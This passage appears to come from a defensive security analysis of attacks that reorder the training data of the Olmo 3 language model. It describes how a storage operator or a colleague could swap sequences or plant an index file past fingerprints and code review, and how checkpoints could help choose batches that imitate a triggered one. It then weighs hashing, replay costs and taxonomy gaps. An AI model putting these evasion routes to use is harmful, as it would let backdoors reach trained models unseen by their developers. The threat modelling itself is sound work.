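- The dataset fingerprint stops a resumed run if the dataset has changed, unless someone has switched that protection off. An auditor should look at what goes into it. A fingerprint computed from file names and sizes would be the same after a swap. One computed from the stored bytes would also be the same if the operator changed only the replies.
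- The loader attaches a sequence number to everything it fetches. A log of these numbers would match the planned order perfectly, because the loader asked for the right sequences.
- Google's version of the pipeline mounts the files as read-only. This prevents the training machines from altering them but does not constrain the storage operator.

Hashing each sequence on the training machine and comparing the hash with a list made before the upload would catch the first swapped sequence. The list would take up 23 GB, about a thousandth of the space the text needs. Counting repeats could not replace this check, because a swap creates no repeats and Ai2 deliberately repeated some of its better documents.

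Evaluation on held-out text would reveal serious damage, as it did with an accidental fault in Google's run. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-loader bug that made the run appear to beat Ai2's on training loss. Held-out evaluations showed that the apparent gain was memorisation.

### A colleague who can edit the sampler and read checkpoints

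A colleague with access to the loader could change either its code or its output. Editing the shuffle function would leave a record in the code's history, but placing a prepared index file in the working directory would not. The loader will accept the file if its name contains the right seed, epoch and dataset size. The loader also reopens the file whenever training resumes, so after a crash the colleague could replace it with one whose order is based on the latest checkpoint.

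Checkpoints give the colleague most of a whitebox attacker's knowledge. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, 512 GPUs would complete 1,000 steps in about 18 minutes, so the newest checkpoint would rarely be older than that. The colleague could use it to search for genuine batches that imitate a triggered one. Comparing 300 candidates for each of ten batches would take about 450 GPU-hours, or $900 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimate. The colleague could easily hide that much computing among ordinary experiments. Whether the attack would work is less clear, because nobody has shown it on a language model of this size and the colleague would be matching batches using slightly outdated parameters.

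The dataset fingerprint doesn't help here because the data hasn't changed. Code review would catch a clumsy edit to the sampler but not a planted file. Recomputing the order with a clean copy of the loader and comparing it with the saved file would expose both in minutes. If the machines have separate working directories, each has its own copy of the file, and the auditor has to compare them all. An attacker who altered one machine's copy would control only the sequences that machine handles.

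That comparison fails if the edited code saves the correct file and then gives the training run something else. Catching this requires a record of what training actually read. *SwaFlow* (2026), a newer set of open language models, comes with code for such a comparison. It also computes each position in the order from the seed when needed instead of storing an index file, so the colleague in this example couldn't plant a false one. The colleague could still edit the checking code, unless someone else runs it from a separate copy on a record the colleague can't change.

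Google's reproduction is an unusually strong check on the crudest attacks. Amirkhanyan and colleagues started from Ai2's initial weights, used their own loader and different hardware, and matched Ai2's loss curve over all 1.41 million steps. If someone at Ai2 had heavily altered the data order for much of the run, the two curves should have diverged. But the curves matched even though Google simplified the learning-rate schedule, so the comparison isn't sensitive enough to rule out a small change in order, let alone an attack limited to ten chosen batches.

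Outsiders who want to check the exact order also can't be sure that the released data mix is identical to the one used in training. Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mix as the actual tokens used in training, but Amirkhanyan and colleagues list their use of the public mix as one of their simplifications of the recipe. The loader shuffles a list as long as the dataset, so even one missing sequence would produce a completely different order. An auditor would have to confirm that the two datasets are identical before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

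### What replay would cost

Replaying segments with a clean loader and the public copy of the text could catch either attacker. Replaying 1,000 steps would take about 151 GPU-hours and cost about $300, at the speed and price Ettinger and colleagues give. The table's assumptions are 1,414 segments, ten altered batches and a replay precise enough to reveal any alteration.

| Segments replayed | Cost | Chance of detection, all ten batches in one segment | Chance of detection, one batch in each of ten segments |
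|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $4,200 | 1% | 9% |
| 141 | $43,000 | 10% | 65% |
| 707 | $214,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

If the storage operator had rearranged the whole run, a single replay would be enough to detect it. But the colleague can put all ten batches in one segment, and Ai2 would have to spend half the cost of the original run for an even chance of finding them. Replaying would be less flexible if only the 21 listed checkpoints were available. One gap between them is 512,000 steps long and would cost about $155,000 to replay.

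Exact replay may be possible. When a machine failure interrupted the second stage of Google's run, the resumed run repeated 127 steps with no difference in the logged loss. Google used its own chips and software, so this doesn't establish that Ai2's GPUs would repeat a segment as exactly. Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state with every checkpoint, which makes the newer models easier to replay.

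### Where NIST and MITRE would put these attackers

In a presentation of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev lists the attacker's capabilities as query access and control of the training set, the model, and the source code. The list does not include control of the data order.

A colleague who edits the shuffle function has source code control, but planting an index file fits no category because it doesn't change the training text, the model or the source code, and requires no queries. Changing the seed in a settings file doesn't fit either. The storage operator comes closest to having control over the training set, which Vassilev and colleagues define as inserting or modifying examples. Stretching that definition to cover a swap would lead the analyst to inspect the data, which doesn't help here.

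MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, classifies what attackers do rather than the capabilities they have. Its nearest entries are probably those for poisoning training data and compromising the AI supply chain. Poisoning normally means altering data or labels, which neither attacker needs to do. A supply-chain entry could cover a malicious loader from an outside contributor, but it describes how the code gets in, not how it changes the data order. It also fits poorly with a colleague who already has permission to edit the code. MITRE revises the catalogue regularly, so a team should search the current version for entries on data order and sampling before concluding that it has none.

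A team that based its threat model for Olmo 3 on NIST's four attacker capabilities would protect the token files, the weights and the code repository. Those capabilities would not prompt the team to check who can write to the data loader's working directory, where a 2.9 GB file determines the order of the training data for the entire run.
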